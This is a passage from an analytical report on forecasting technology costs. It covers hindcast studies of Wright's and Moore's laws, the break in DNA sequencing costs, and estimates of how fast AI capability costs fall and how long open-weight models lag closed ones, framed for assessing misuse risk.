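Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 products, using the random-walk versions of the two leading rules and only five yearly changes per forecast. Wright's law was again slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The two rules' errors were usually similar in direction and size, so averaging the forecasts would remove little of the error. Wright's law might lose its small advantage in real use, because forecasters would have to predict the future production figures that were supplied in the test.

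Another popular approach is to fit an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found that S-curves mostly did no better than a simple ARIMA model, from the family of time-series models that includes the random walk with drift, and they recommend the simpler model. Their own neural network matched both on established technologies, and its average percentage error on emerging ones was 18% lower than the next best method's.

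The near-tie between rules may not hold for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. It reports that the same learning rate can produce materially different forecasts depending on the forecaster's assumptions, such as whether experience in one region or with one design lowers costs in other regions or for other designs.

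### Putting 53 technologies on one scale

Farmer and Lafond examined how far forecasters can trust a rule for predicting costs, using Moore's law modeled as a random walk. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used every run of five yearly cost changes to forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

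No single technology has a long enough record to test whether a stated 95% range holds 95% of the time. Pooling errors across technologies would solve this, but the errors must first be put on a common scale, because a 30% error is large for milk and small for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by *K*, the size of a typical yearly shock for that technology, and by the square root of *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, the factor by which errors should grow with the horizon *τ*.

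For a forecast two years ahead from five yearly changes, the second number is 1.67. Solar panels have a *K* of 0.15 over their full record, so a price 28% above the forecast gives a rescaled error of 1. For DNA sequencing, *K* is 0.83, and the cost would have to be four times the forecast to give the same rescaled error. If the model is right, rescaled errors for every technology and horizon should follow the same distribution, Student's *t*.

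The forecast errors largely matched the model's predictions. They grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, and their distribution had about the right shape. But the plain random walk underestimated the squared errors by about a factor of two, so the model needed a carry-over of *θ* = 0.63 between years. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match the errors, so the agreement on their overall size is not independent evidence. It is more impressive that one value worked across nearly all 20 horizons.

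The forecasts overlap, so one bad year makes many of them worse, which complicates the statistics. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated records with the same lengths and volatilities as the real ones and applied the same procedure to them. The real errors were compatible with the simulated ones at *θ* = 0.63 and clearly too large for a model without carry-over.

Forecast errors shrank as the number of yearly changes used for each forecast rose from 4 to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's trend were constant. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

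Later solar prices, which the study could not have used, provide a rough check on its forecast. Farmer and Lafond started from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and a decline of about 10% a year, which implies about $0.45 in 2019. The actual price, from the Our World in Data series, was about $0.34 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was about a third too high, well within its error bars.

### Faster technologies are more volatile

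The link between speed and volatility is the most important finding for AI. The fitted line, *K* = 0.02 + 0.76*μ*, accounts for 87% of the variation in *K* across the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect such a link. They suggested that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

The table gives their estimates for solar panels and the five fastest technologies. The last column is *K* divided by *μ*, which expresses the size of a typical shock in years of normal progress.

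| Technology | *μ* | Fall in cost per year | *K*, measured | *K*, from the line | Shock in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 57% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 44% | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 0.45 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

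The evidence for fast technologies is limited, because these five are the only ones in the set whose costs fell by more than about 12% a year, and none fell by between 12% and 30%. Transistors were 40% less volatile than the line implies, and DNA sequencing was about a quarter more volatile. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve on which volatility (*K*) rises less than proportionally with the rate of cost decline (*μ*), with *K* about 0.51*μ*^0.72. This curve agrees with the line for solar panels but not for anything much faster. For a cost that falls tenfold a year, the line gives a *K* of 1.8 and the curve gives 0.9. A single year's shock would then stay within a factor of about 32 of the trend 95% of the time according to the line, and within a factor of 6 according to the curve.

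"Less predictable" here refers to the cost on a given date. The date when a cost will fall below a threshold is easier to predict for a fast-improving technology, because it makes up for a bad year quickly and needs fewer years to reach the threshold. At solar's rate, a tenfold reduction takes 23 years, and the accumulated shocks typically move the date by about seven years either way. A technology whose cost halves every year needs 3.3 years, and with a *K* of 0.55 the typical error is about a year and a half. Both error estimates leave out uncertainty about the slope and assume that the old trend continues.

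### The break in DNA sequencing costs

The early trend in DNA sequencing costs did not continue. The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell fairly steadily, by about 35% a year, from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007. These figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, whose series Farmer and Lafond used.

Around the start of 2008, the large sequencing centres switched from the Sanger method, which handles DNA fragments individually, to machines that read huge numbers of fragments in parallel. The cost of sequencing a genome fell to about $340,000 by October 2008 and about $7,700 by October 2011. Over the next three years it fell only to about $5,700, but by October 2015 it had dropped to $1,200. It then fell by only about 12% a year, to about $500 in 2022.

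A forecaster applying the random-walk method to these figures in October 2007 would have had six yearly changes to work from. The forecast for October 2008 would have been $4.6 million, with a 95% range of $2.8 million to $7.7 million, which was 14 times the true figure. Taking *K* from the relationship across technologies, instead of from six years of steady change, would have widened the range only to between $2.2 million and $9.7 million. The forecast for 2013 would have been too high by a factor of about 100.

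A forecaster in October 2011 would have made the opposite mistake. The previous five changes averaged a fall of 76% a year, which implied a cost of about $430 in 2013. The actual cost was $5,100. The record was so erratic by then that the 95% range extended a factor of 100 in each direction, so it included the actual cost but also almost any other plausible forecast.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. Their pooled errors support this on average, but technologies with longer records contribute many more forecasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, while DNA sequencing accounts for 28. They report that weighting every technology equally does not qualitatively change the results. The cause of the 2008 break in sequencing costs was also visible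 beforehand, since the first of the new machines had been on sale since 2005. A forecaster using only past costs could not have anticipated the break, but somebody who worked in a sequencing laboratory might have.

### From logarithms back to money

Alberth (2007), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, found a subtler problem, which also gets worse with volatility. Alberth fitted Wright's law to the prices of 12 technologies, including the Ford Model T, nuclear plants and Brazilian ethanol, and forecast prices over the next one to six doublings of cumulative production. A doubling usually took two to six years, and up to 130 forecasts covered that distance.

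The forecasts were unbiased when measured in logarithms, with errors spread evenly around zero, but in dollars they were too low on average, and increasingly so at longer horizons. This is because a doubling in cost adds more dollars than a halving removes. If the forecast is $100 and the true cost is equally likely to be $200 or $50, the average outcome is $125. When logarithmic errors follow a normal distribution with variance *s*², the average cost is exp(*s*²/2) times the median. Two years ahead, counting only future shocks, the average is 2% above the median for solar panels and twice the median for DNA sequencing.

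Whether to correct for this depends on what the forecast is for. A government that will buy regardless of the price should budget for the average, which requires the correction. The correction isn't needed to forecast the date by which a cost has an even chance of having fallen below a threshold, because that date depends on the median.

Alberth also tried to forecast how much extra money buyers would have to spend before a new technology matched the price of the old one, with poor results. For Brazilian ethanol, the curve's estimate came within a factor of ten of the actual total only after about 70% of the extra spending had taken place. Estimates for gas-fired power plants were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more, even though forecasts of the plants' costs two doublings ahead were within about 20%. When a cost falls slowly towards its target, a small error in the slope greatly shifts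 the point at which the cost reaches that target.

### Curves against experts

The usual alternative to a cost curve is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' ranges for future costs from existing surveys and generated forecasts from past data with four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws. They then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

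The curves' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the curves' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were too pessimistic, with medians above the true cost in five cases out of six. Meng, Way and colleagues attribute this to policies and market changes that affected the whole energy sector. Because the six technologies moved together over a single decade, the result is closer to one observation than to six, and the researchers warn against concluding that curves are generally more accurate than experts.

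*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, a 2020 survey, found that wind power experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted five years earlier. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that much in a decade. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many published projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

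American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power erred in the other direction, and for several decades were too low by roughly a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond cite them as an example of how vested interests and shared assumptions can bias experts. Early forecasts for solar panels were also too optimistic. Alberth reproduces a 2004 comparison in which engineers' estimates and learning curves were both far off, partly because the people using the curves had assumed that production would keep growing by as much as 50% a year. Since expert forecasts have erred in both directions, there is no standard correction to apply to them.

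Experts may be more useful when asked about the technology instead of its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. The forecaster then takes learning rates from older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. A similar approach would have suited DNA sequencing, where forecasters could have taken the ordinary rate of progress from the curve and asked a specialist whether a replacement was near.

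### Do the results apply to other technologies?

All of these datasets over-represent successful technologies, because products that fail early don't leave long price records. Alberth admits that every technology in the study had achieved some success. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves, and say that this probably causes a strong sample bias.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further by dropping 13 technologies that had not clearly improved. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. Another was Brazilian ethanol, which got about 5% cheaper each year, but with yearly shocks of around 22%, so the fall was not statistically significant. Dropping such cases makes the remaining trends look steadier than trends in general. The filter also uses the full record, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. Farmer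 and Lafond reply that they set out to study improving technologies. Nagy and colleagues give a better answer, because they used no such filter and still found costs forecastable. The filter is a fairly minor problem for a capability whose cost is already falling fast, but the hindcasts don't show how likely the fall is to stop altogether.

Changes in product quality, as with televisions, probably make the reported accuracy too low. Farmer and Lafond therefore regard their results as a lower bound on the accuracy that better data would allow, and removing doubtful series changed those results little. The genome institute did adjust for quality, by assuming that newer machines had to read each stretch of DNA about 30 times to match six reads with the old method.

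Farmer and Lafond repeated their test 10,000 times, each time discarding a random half of their technologies, and errors still grew with the forecast horizon in the same pattern. That is reassuring about technologies like the ones they had, but 39 of the 53 were chemicals and metals. The 51 products of Lafond and colleagues do not include DNA sequencing, since it had no production data. Even the best-documented fast technologies may not improve at a constant rate, because the improvement of information technology has itself sped up over many decades. Nagy and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over shorter periods.

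The main studies are also not fully independent of one another. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote all three large hindcasts, which draw on the same database, and Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews the time-series models as a decade of work at one institute, INET Oxford. Outside evidence supports these studies' finding that simple extrapolation works fairly well, but doesn't match their results on every point. Lafond and colleagues note that a later version of Alberth's study found Wright's law vastly superior to a time trend, whereas they had found the two almost tied. INET Oxford is now extending its work to how fast AI improves and spreads.

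## How fast the cost of a fixed AI capability is falling

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% a year to a factor of 900 a year. They differ so much mainly because they measure different quantities, and some do not hold capability fixed. Some researchers report percentages and others report factors. A 50% annual fall is a factor of 2, an 80% fall is a factor of 5, and a 90% fall is a factor of 10.

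### The token price of a given score

The simplest way to measure the decline is to choose a test, set a minimum score and track the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that reaches it. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) does this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open-weight model from Meta matched that score for $0.06, so the price had fallen tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, the price fell by a factor of 62 in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year.

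Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied the same method to six benchmarks in 2025 and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell by a factor of 40 per year.

The lowest rate in the range is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test, where the price fell from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months across six successively cheaper models. The highest is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months across four models. That is roughly a 60-fold fall, and it would reach 900-fold only if the same pace continued for a full year. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

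The estimated rate of decline also depends on the fitting method. The price of GPT-4-level performance on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 to $0.12 in 21 months. A random walk with drift estimates the rate from only the first and last prices, which gives a 26-fold drop per year. Epoch's estimate of 40-fold per year comes from a trend line that starts at $53, above the first actual price, and ends at $0.08, below the last.

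### The cost of completing the test

Token prices alone can mislead a forecaster because they leave out how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of 5 a year, even though each token cost nearly three times as much.

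Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest token prices available at the time, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(cost) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ logit(score) + *β*₂*t*,

where *t* is the date in years and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient *β*₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at an unchanged score, so the cost falls by a factor of exp(−*β*₂) each year. It plays the same role as −*μ* in Moore's law.

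Their main results use only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly factor, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 |

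Gundlach and colleagues summarize these estimates as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year. The evidence is weakest for the benchmark most like cyber work. The frontier estimate for that benchmark uses 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall in cost.

They also split GPQA Diamond into bands by score. The cost fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band and by a factor of only 1.7 per year in the lowest.

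Costs fell even faster on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning programming tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, and Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for $0.0014. Across all score levels, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a factor of 64 a year. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give factors from 33 to 146. Each of these curves starts with the first model to reach a given score, and that model was seldom designed to do so cheaply, so costs fall steeply at first.

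In September 2026, Epoch AI published the most recent estimate of this kind, a 13-fold fall in cost each year, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Zhu (2026) writes in *The Price of Intelligence* that the work behind the estimate tracks the cost of completing tasks since 2023 across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

### Price indexes for the whole market

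Economists usually measure prices across a market with an index. A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month. A hedonic index estimates how much of a product's price is due to its quality, then tracks how the price of a given level of quality changes.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, built both kinds from models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every developer. Holding capability, speed and a few other features constant, they found that prices fell by 71% a year (a factor of 3.4) between February 2024 and October 2026. The prices of models already on sale fell by only 14% a year. When they weighted those models by use, prices rose by 11% a year, because two popular models had started with promotional prices that later went up.

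Zhu's hedonic index fell more slowly, by 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. A matched-model index fell by 7% a year over the same period. All of the hedonic index's decline came in 2025, half of it in two months when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. This is weak evidence against Epoch's factor of 13, because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

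Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 40% to 29%, and by more under other statistical treatments. If this exposure inflates the scores of cheap new models, every estimate of the price fall that relies on public benchmarks is too high. Forecasters can limit the problem by using tests whose questions developers have not seen.

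Some studies track prices without holding capability constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into tiers and found that token prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier, 1.55 years in the middle tier and 3.59 years among flagships. The fits are poor, and time explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. The paper also defined the tiers largely by price, so a model that gets much cheaper moves to a lower tier, which hides part of the fall. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compared GPT-3, at $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 in 2026. That is a fall of about a factor of 2 a year, but Luna is a far better model, so the price of GPT-3's level of capability fell at least that fast.

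### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it prices | Which models | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens | Cheapest above a score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| WeirdML | Tasks | Cheapest above a score | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | About 64 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Completed tasks | Cost frontier | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Appenzeller | Tokens | Cheapest above a score | 2021 to 2024 | 10 |
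| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark | Price-performance frontier | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens | All, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4 |
| Du, economy tier | Tokens, capability not fixed | Under $0.50 per million | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 |
| Zhu | Tokens | All, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

Including every model lowers the estimated rate of decline, because many models are neither cheap nor popular. Gundlach and colleagues got rates nearly twice as high from the frontier as from all models. Giving more weight to heavily used models also raises the estimate. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that the cost fell by a factor of 7 per year when every model counted equally and by a factor of 22 when heavily used models counted more.

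Estimates depend on the period they cover because prices fall in bursts. Du found a break in the trend in May 2024, when GPT-4o and a very cheap DeepSeek model came out in quick succession. Zhu's main index starts in January 2025, after that burst, while most of the higher estimates include it.

The choice of capability threshold may affect the estimated rate of decline most. Abilities that were recently at the frontier have become cheaper much faster than modest ones. Zhu also tracked the token price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. That price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for the median capability of January 2025 and by a factor of 2.3 for the top quarter.

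All of these studies use list prices, which can differ from what people pay. Discounts for repeated text, overnight processing or large contracts do not appear in public records. If these discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than the indexes. The average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell by only 17% a year, but that figure also reflects changes in which models people bought.

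For forecasting misuse, the most relevant estimates measure the cost of completing a task with the cheapest model that can do it. An attacker has no reason to buy an average model and has to pay for every token, including those spent on failed attempts. The best current estimate is therefore that the cost falls by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year, which is a *μ* of 1.6 to 2.6, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing.

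That range describes abilities in general, and a particular ability can fall well outside it. GPT-5.6 Luna came out eleven weeks after OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5, at a fifth of the token price. Kaliaperumal reports that it beat GPT-5.5 on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work. However, Luna scored 41% on a test of recalling details from very long documents, where GPT-5.5 scored 82%. Luna therefore lowered the per-token price of matching GPT-5.5 on most of the work tests, but not on long-document recall.

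### What makes the cost fall

Gundlach and colleagues attributed the decline to cheaper chips, better algorithms and competition. Chips of a given performance get about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.4. Any company can host an open-weight model, so hosts have thin profit margins, and price declines for these models should mostly reflect better technology. Those prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. Dividing that by 1.4 leaves a factor of a little over 3 for algorithms, which here include better training data and model design. The rest of the overall decline, a factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME, would then come from shrinking profit margins.

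The threefold figure for algorithms depends on counting only open-weight models on the price-performance frontier. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the yearly factor on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2, which is less than cheaper chips alone would produce.

Much of the algorithmic gain comes from using a smaller model, or a smaller part of one, for the same work. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that a model with one billion parameters could outperform one with 175 billion from three years earlier. Developers can train small models on the reasoning of large ones, a technique called distillation. They can also build models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computing by a factor of 18. Newer models also often reach an answer in fewer words, as in the FrontierMath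 example.

Several of these gains cannot continue indefinitely. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model at least four times cheaper to run, but there are few bits left to remove. DeepSeek-R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15, and Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. Competition can remove such a margin only once, because profit margins can't stay below zero for long. Epoch AI also expects that models below some size won't be capable of general agentic work, and notes that heavily distilled models already seem more brittle.

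Developers rarely cut the prices of existing models. On OpenRouter, list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly records. The cost of a capability therefore falls in steps, each time someone releases a cheaper model that has it. A smooth curve gives a reasonable average rate of decline over several releases but is a poor guide to the cost in any particular month.

### Why the frontier gets more expensive

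The newest abilities are getting more expensive to use, even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because these models were larger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on a set of abstract puzzles. After adjusting for the higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues found about half as much improvement among frontier models on GPQA Diamond.

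A capability may be too expensive for most attackers when it first appears, and the forecaster then has to add the time it takes to become affordable. If the first model to complete a task costs $50,000 per success, the cost will reach $200 after 2.4 years if it falls tenfold a year, or after 3.4 years if it falls fivefold a year.

The wait for a new capability to become cheap gets longer if starting costs keep rising. If the starting cost of new capabilities rises by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that appears one year later starts *g* times more expensive. If the cost of any given capability then falls by a factor of *r* each year, the later one takes an extra ln(*g*)/ln(*r*) years to reach the same price. With *g* = 3 and *r* = 10, the wait grows by about six months for each year of frontier progress. With *g* = 18 and *r* = 5, it grows by 1.8 years.

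The rising trend is uncertain because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. It also matters less where starting costs are low. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, so that capability may already be affordable or may soon become so.

### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that high running costs will persist. Ord thinks reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves models mainly by helping them make good use of longer outputs. Users then pay for those longer outputs each time they run the model, whereas the developer pays for training once.

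Ord supported this with data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Dividing the budget per task by this time horizon gives an hourly cost. At their most economical points, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. But reaching a horizon of an hour and a half with o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would make the longest tasks a model can do affordable much later than METR's trend suggests.

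In METR's records of individual runs, however, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of over $10. Ord's figure is higher because Ord divides the whole budget by the horizon, although that budget must also cover the most expensive successes on much longer tasks, which help to raise the horizon. Successful runs near each model's horizon cost roughly 3% of what a human would, and that share shows no upward trend. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months.

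This reply is convincing about the trend but less so about the 3%. Models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so the typical task probably costs more than the typical successful one. Including failures noticeably raises the cost for some reasoning models. Ord had also warned that the source used o1's prices to estimate the costs of o3 and GPT-5, which may have made them look too expensive.

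Both calculations concern models that were at the frontier when they came out. Epoch mainly objects that Ord's analysis leaves out how quickly the cost of the same work falls after release. Even if Ord is right, the cost would start higher but would not fall more slowly.

### The cost of training to a fixed level

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) brings together three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 3, but they measured the cost of running models, not training them, so the three estimates are close partly by coincidence.

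Epoch's figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Chips also get cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, and the two trends together imply that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls about fourfold a year, close to the rate for image classifiers.

Models from 2023 to 2025 suggest a much faster decline. The compute needed to reach a given level on a combined index of benchmark scores, measured by the smallest training run that had reached it by each date, fell by a median factor of 16 a year. A weighted average across levels gives a factor of nearly 60, and individual levels range from 2 to 30,000, so the estimate is meaningful only to an order of magnitude.

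The newer figure is higher partly because it includes the later stages of training, and because developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of better models. But some of the gains it counts as training improvements come from elsewhere. Reasoning models score higher by using more compute when they run, and some developers train for the benchmarks.

The gap between the estimates greatly affects who can train which models. If the cost falls fourfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train will cost $10,000 after about six and a half years. If algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 16 a year and chips by a further factor of 1.4, that will take about three years. The faster rate applies only to developers following others, because someone must already have built the better model.

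### Learning rates for AI

The estimates above all track cost over time rather than against cumulative production, so none is an experience curve in Wright's sense. Fitting one would require choosing a measure of production, and the candidate measures grow at very different rates. The table uses Sahal's identity, *b* = *μ*/*g*, to show how much the choice matters. It assumes that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year and that cumulative production grows as fast as the measure in the first column.

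| Measure of production | Yearly growth factor | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 70% to 82% |
| World capacity for running AI agents | 4.6 | 52% to 65% |
| Tokens processed on OpenRouter | About 35 | 27% to 36% |

The first two growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The third is calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures, which show weekly traffic on OpenRouter rising from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and some of its growth may come from customers switching from other sellers.

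A forecaster who measures experience in tokens would conclude that AI costs fall with experience somewhat faster than solar panel costs do, and one who measures it in chips, that they fall faster than the costs of almost any other technology on record. It is also doubtful that answering more questions is what makes models cheaper, since so much of the gain comes from research. A time trend avoids the problem, but it can't show what would happen to costs if, for example, export controls halved the supply of chips.

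### How the early forecasts did

Appenzeller reported that the price of a fixed capability had fallen tenfold a year, and warned that the rate might slow. Token prices have since fallen more slowly. At the tenfold rate, the price of scoring 42 on MMLU would have dropped from $0.06 per million tokens in November 2024 to about a quarter of a cent by late March 2026. The cheapest of the 318 models whose prices Du collected that month cost one cent per million input tokens, so the price had fallen by a factor of 6 at most, or 3.7 a year. Zhu's figures for the cheapest models above a fixed capability are lower still, at factors of 1.6 and 2.3 a year.

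The forecast was much more accurate for the cost of completing a test. Gundlach and colleagues' intervals include a factor of 10 for all three benchmarks, although two of the three central estimates are about half that. Epoch's latest figure, 13, is slightly above 10. Neither source provides a clean check on the forecast, because both use some data from before it was made.

The top of Epoch's 2025 range, a 900-fold fall in cost per year, has not held up as a general rate. In the fastest-falling band that Gundlach and colleagues found, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year. By February 2026, Epoch was describing its earlier estimate as poor evidence because it left out reasoning models and was vulnerable to developers training for the benchmarks. Epoch then suggested a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year, a little below the figure it published that September.

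Appenzeller's MMLU forecast was off by a factor of about 4 after 16 months, which is unremarkable for such a fast-moving technology. Farmer and Lafond's data suggest two volatilities for a tenfold yearly decline, and even with the lower one, random shocks alone would typically produce an error of nearly a factor of 3 over that time. The error also makes no practical difference to misuse, since anyone who can afford a quarter of a cent per million tokens can afford a cent. Errors matter more for capabilities that are still expensive, and the measured declines for those have been faster.

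## How long open-weight models take to catch up

A closed developer keeps control over a capability, however far prices fall, until an open-weight model matches it. Published estimates of this open-weight lag for 2026 models range from about two to about eight months. They differ largely because analysts use different tests and count the months differently.

### Measuring a lag

To measure the lag, analysts usually take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days from that model's release to the day the open model's weights became downloadable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days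 earlier.

The measured lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because scores rise in steps. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The lag is therefore eight months counting from GPT-5 but five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Raschka and Epoch both count from a closed model at least as good as the open one, which gives the shorter figure.

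Scores are also noisy, so Epoch counts an open model as caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and the open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. This rule gave an average lag of four months in early 2026. The lag would have been six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. A drawback of Epoch's rule is that noisier scores make it easier for an open model to count as caught up.

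An open model's lag behind closed models is shortest on the day it is released. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but closed models had reached its level 93 days earlier. For a forecaster, the time between open releases therefore matters as much as the lag on release day. Suppose closed models improve steadily, and every three months somebody publishes an open model that is three months behind. A closed capability that is exactly three months old on the day of an open release is matched that day. One that is slightly younger isn't matched until the next release, when it is nearly six months old. On average, open models take four and a half months to match a closed capability.

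### Levels that nobody has matched yet

An average over past lags leaves out the capabilities that open models have yet to match, which tend to be the newest and hardest. Here is an invented example, as it would look at the start of December:

| Level | Closed models reached it | Open models reached it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | April | 3 months |
| B | February | June | 4 months |
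| C | April | September | 5 months |
| D | May | Not yet | 7 months so far |
| E | August | Not yet | 4 months so far |

In the three cases where open models have caught up, they took an average of four months. But they still haven't matched D after seven months, and even if they matched both D and E tomorrow, the average would rise to 4.6 months.

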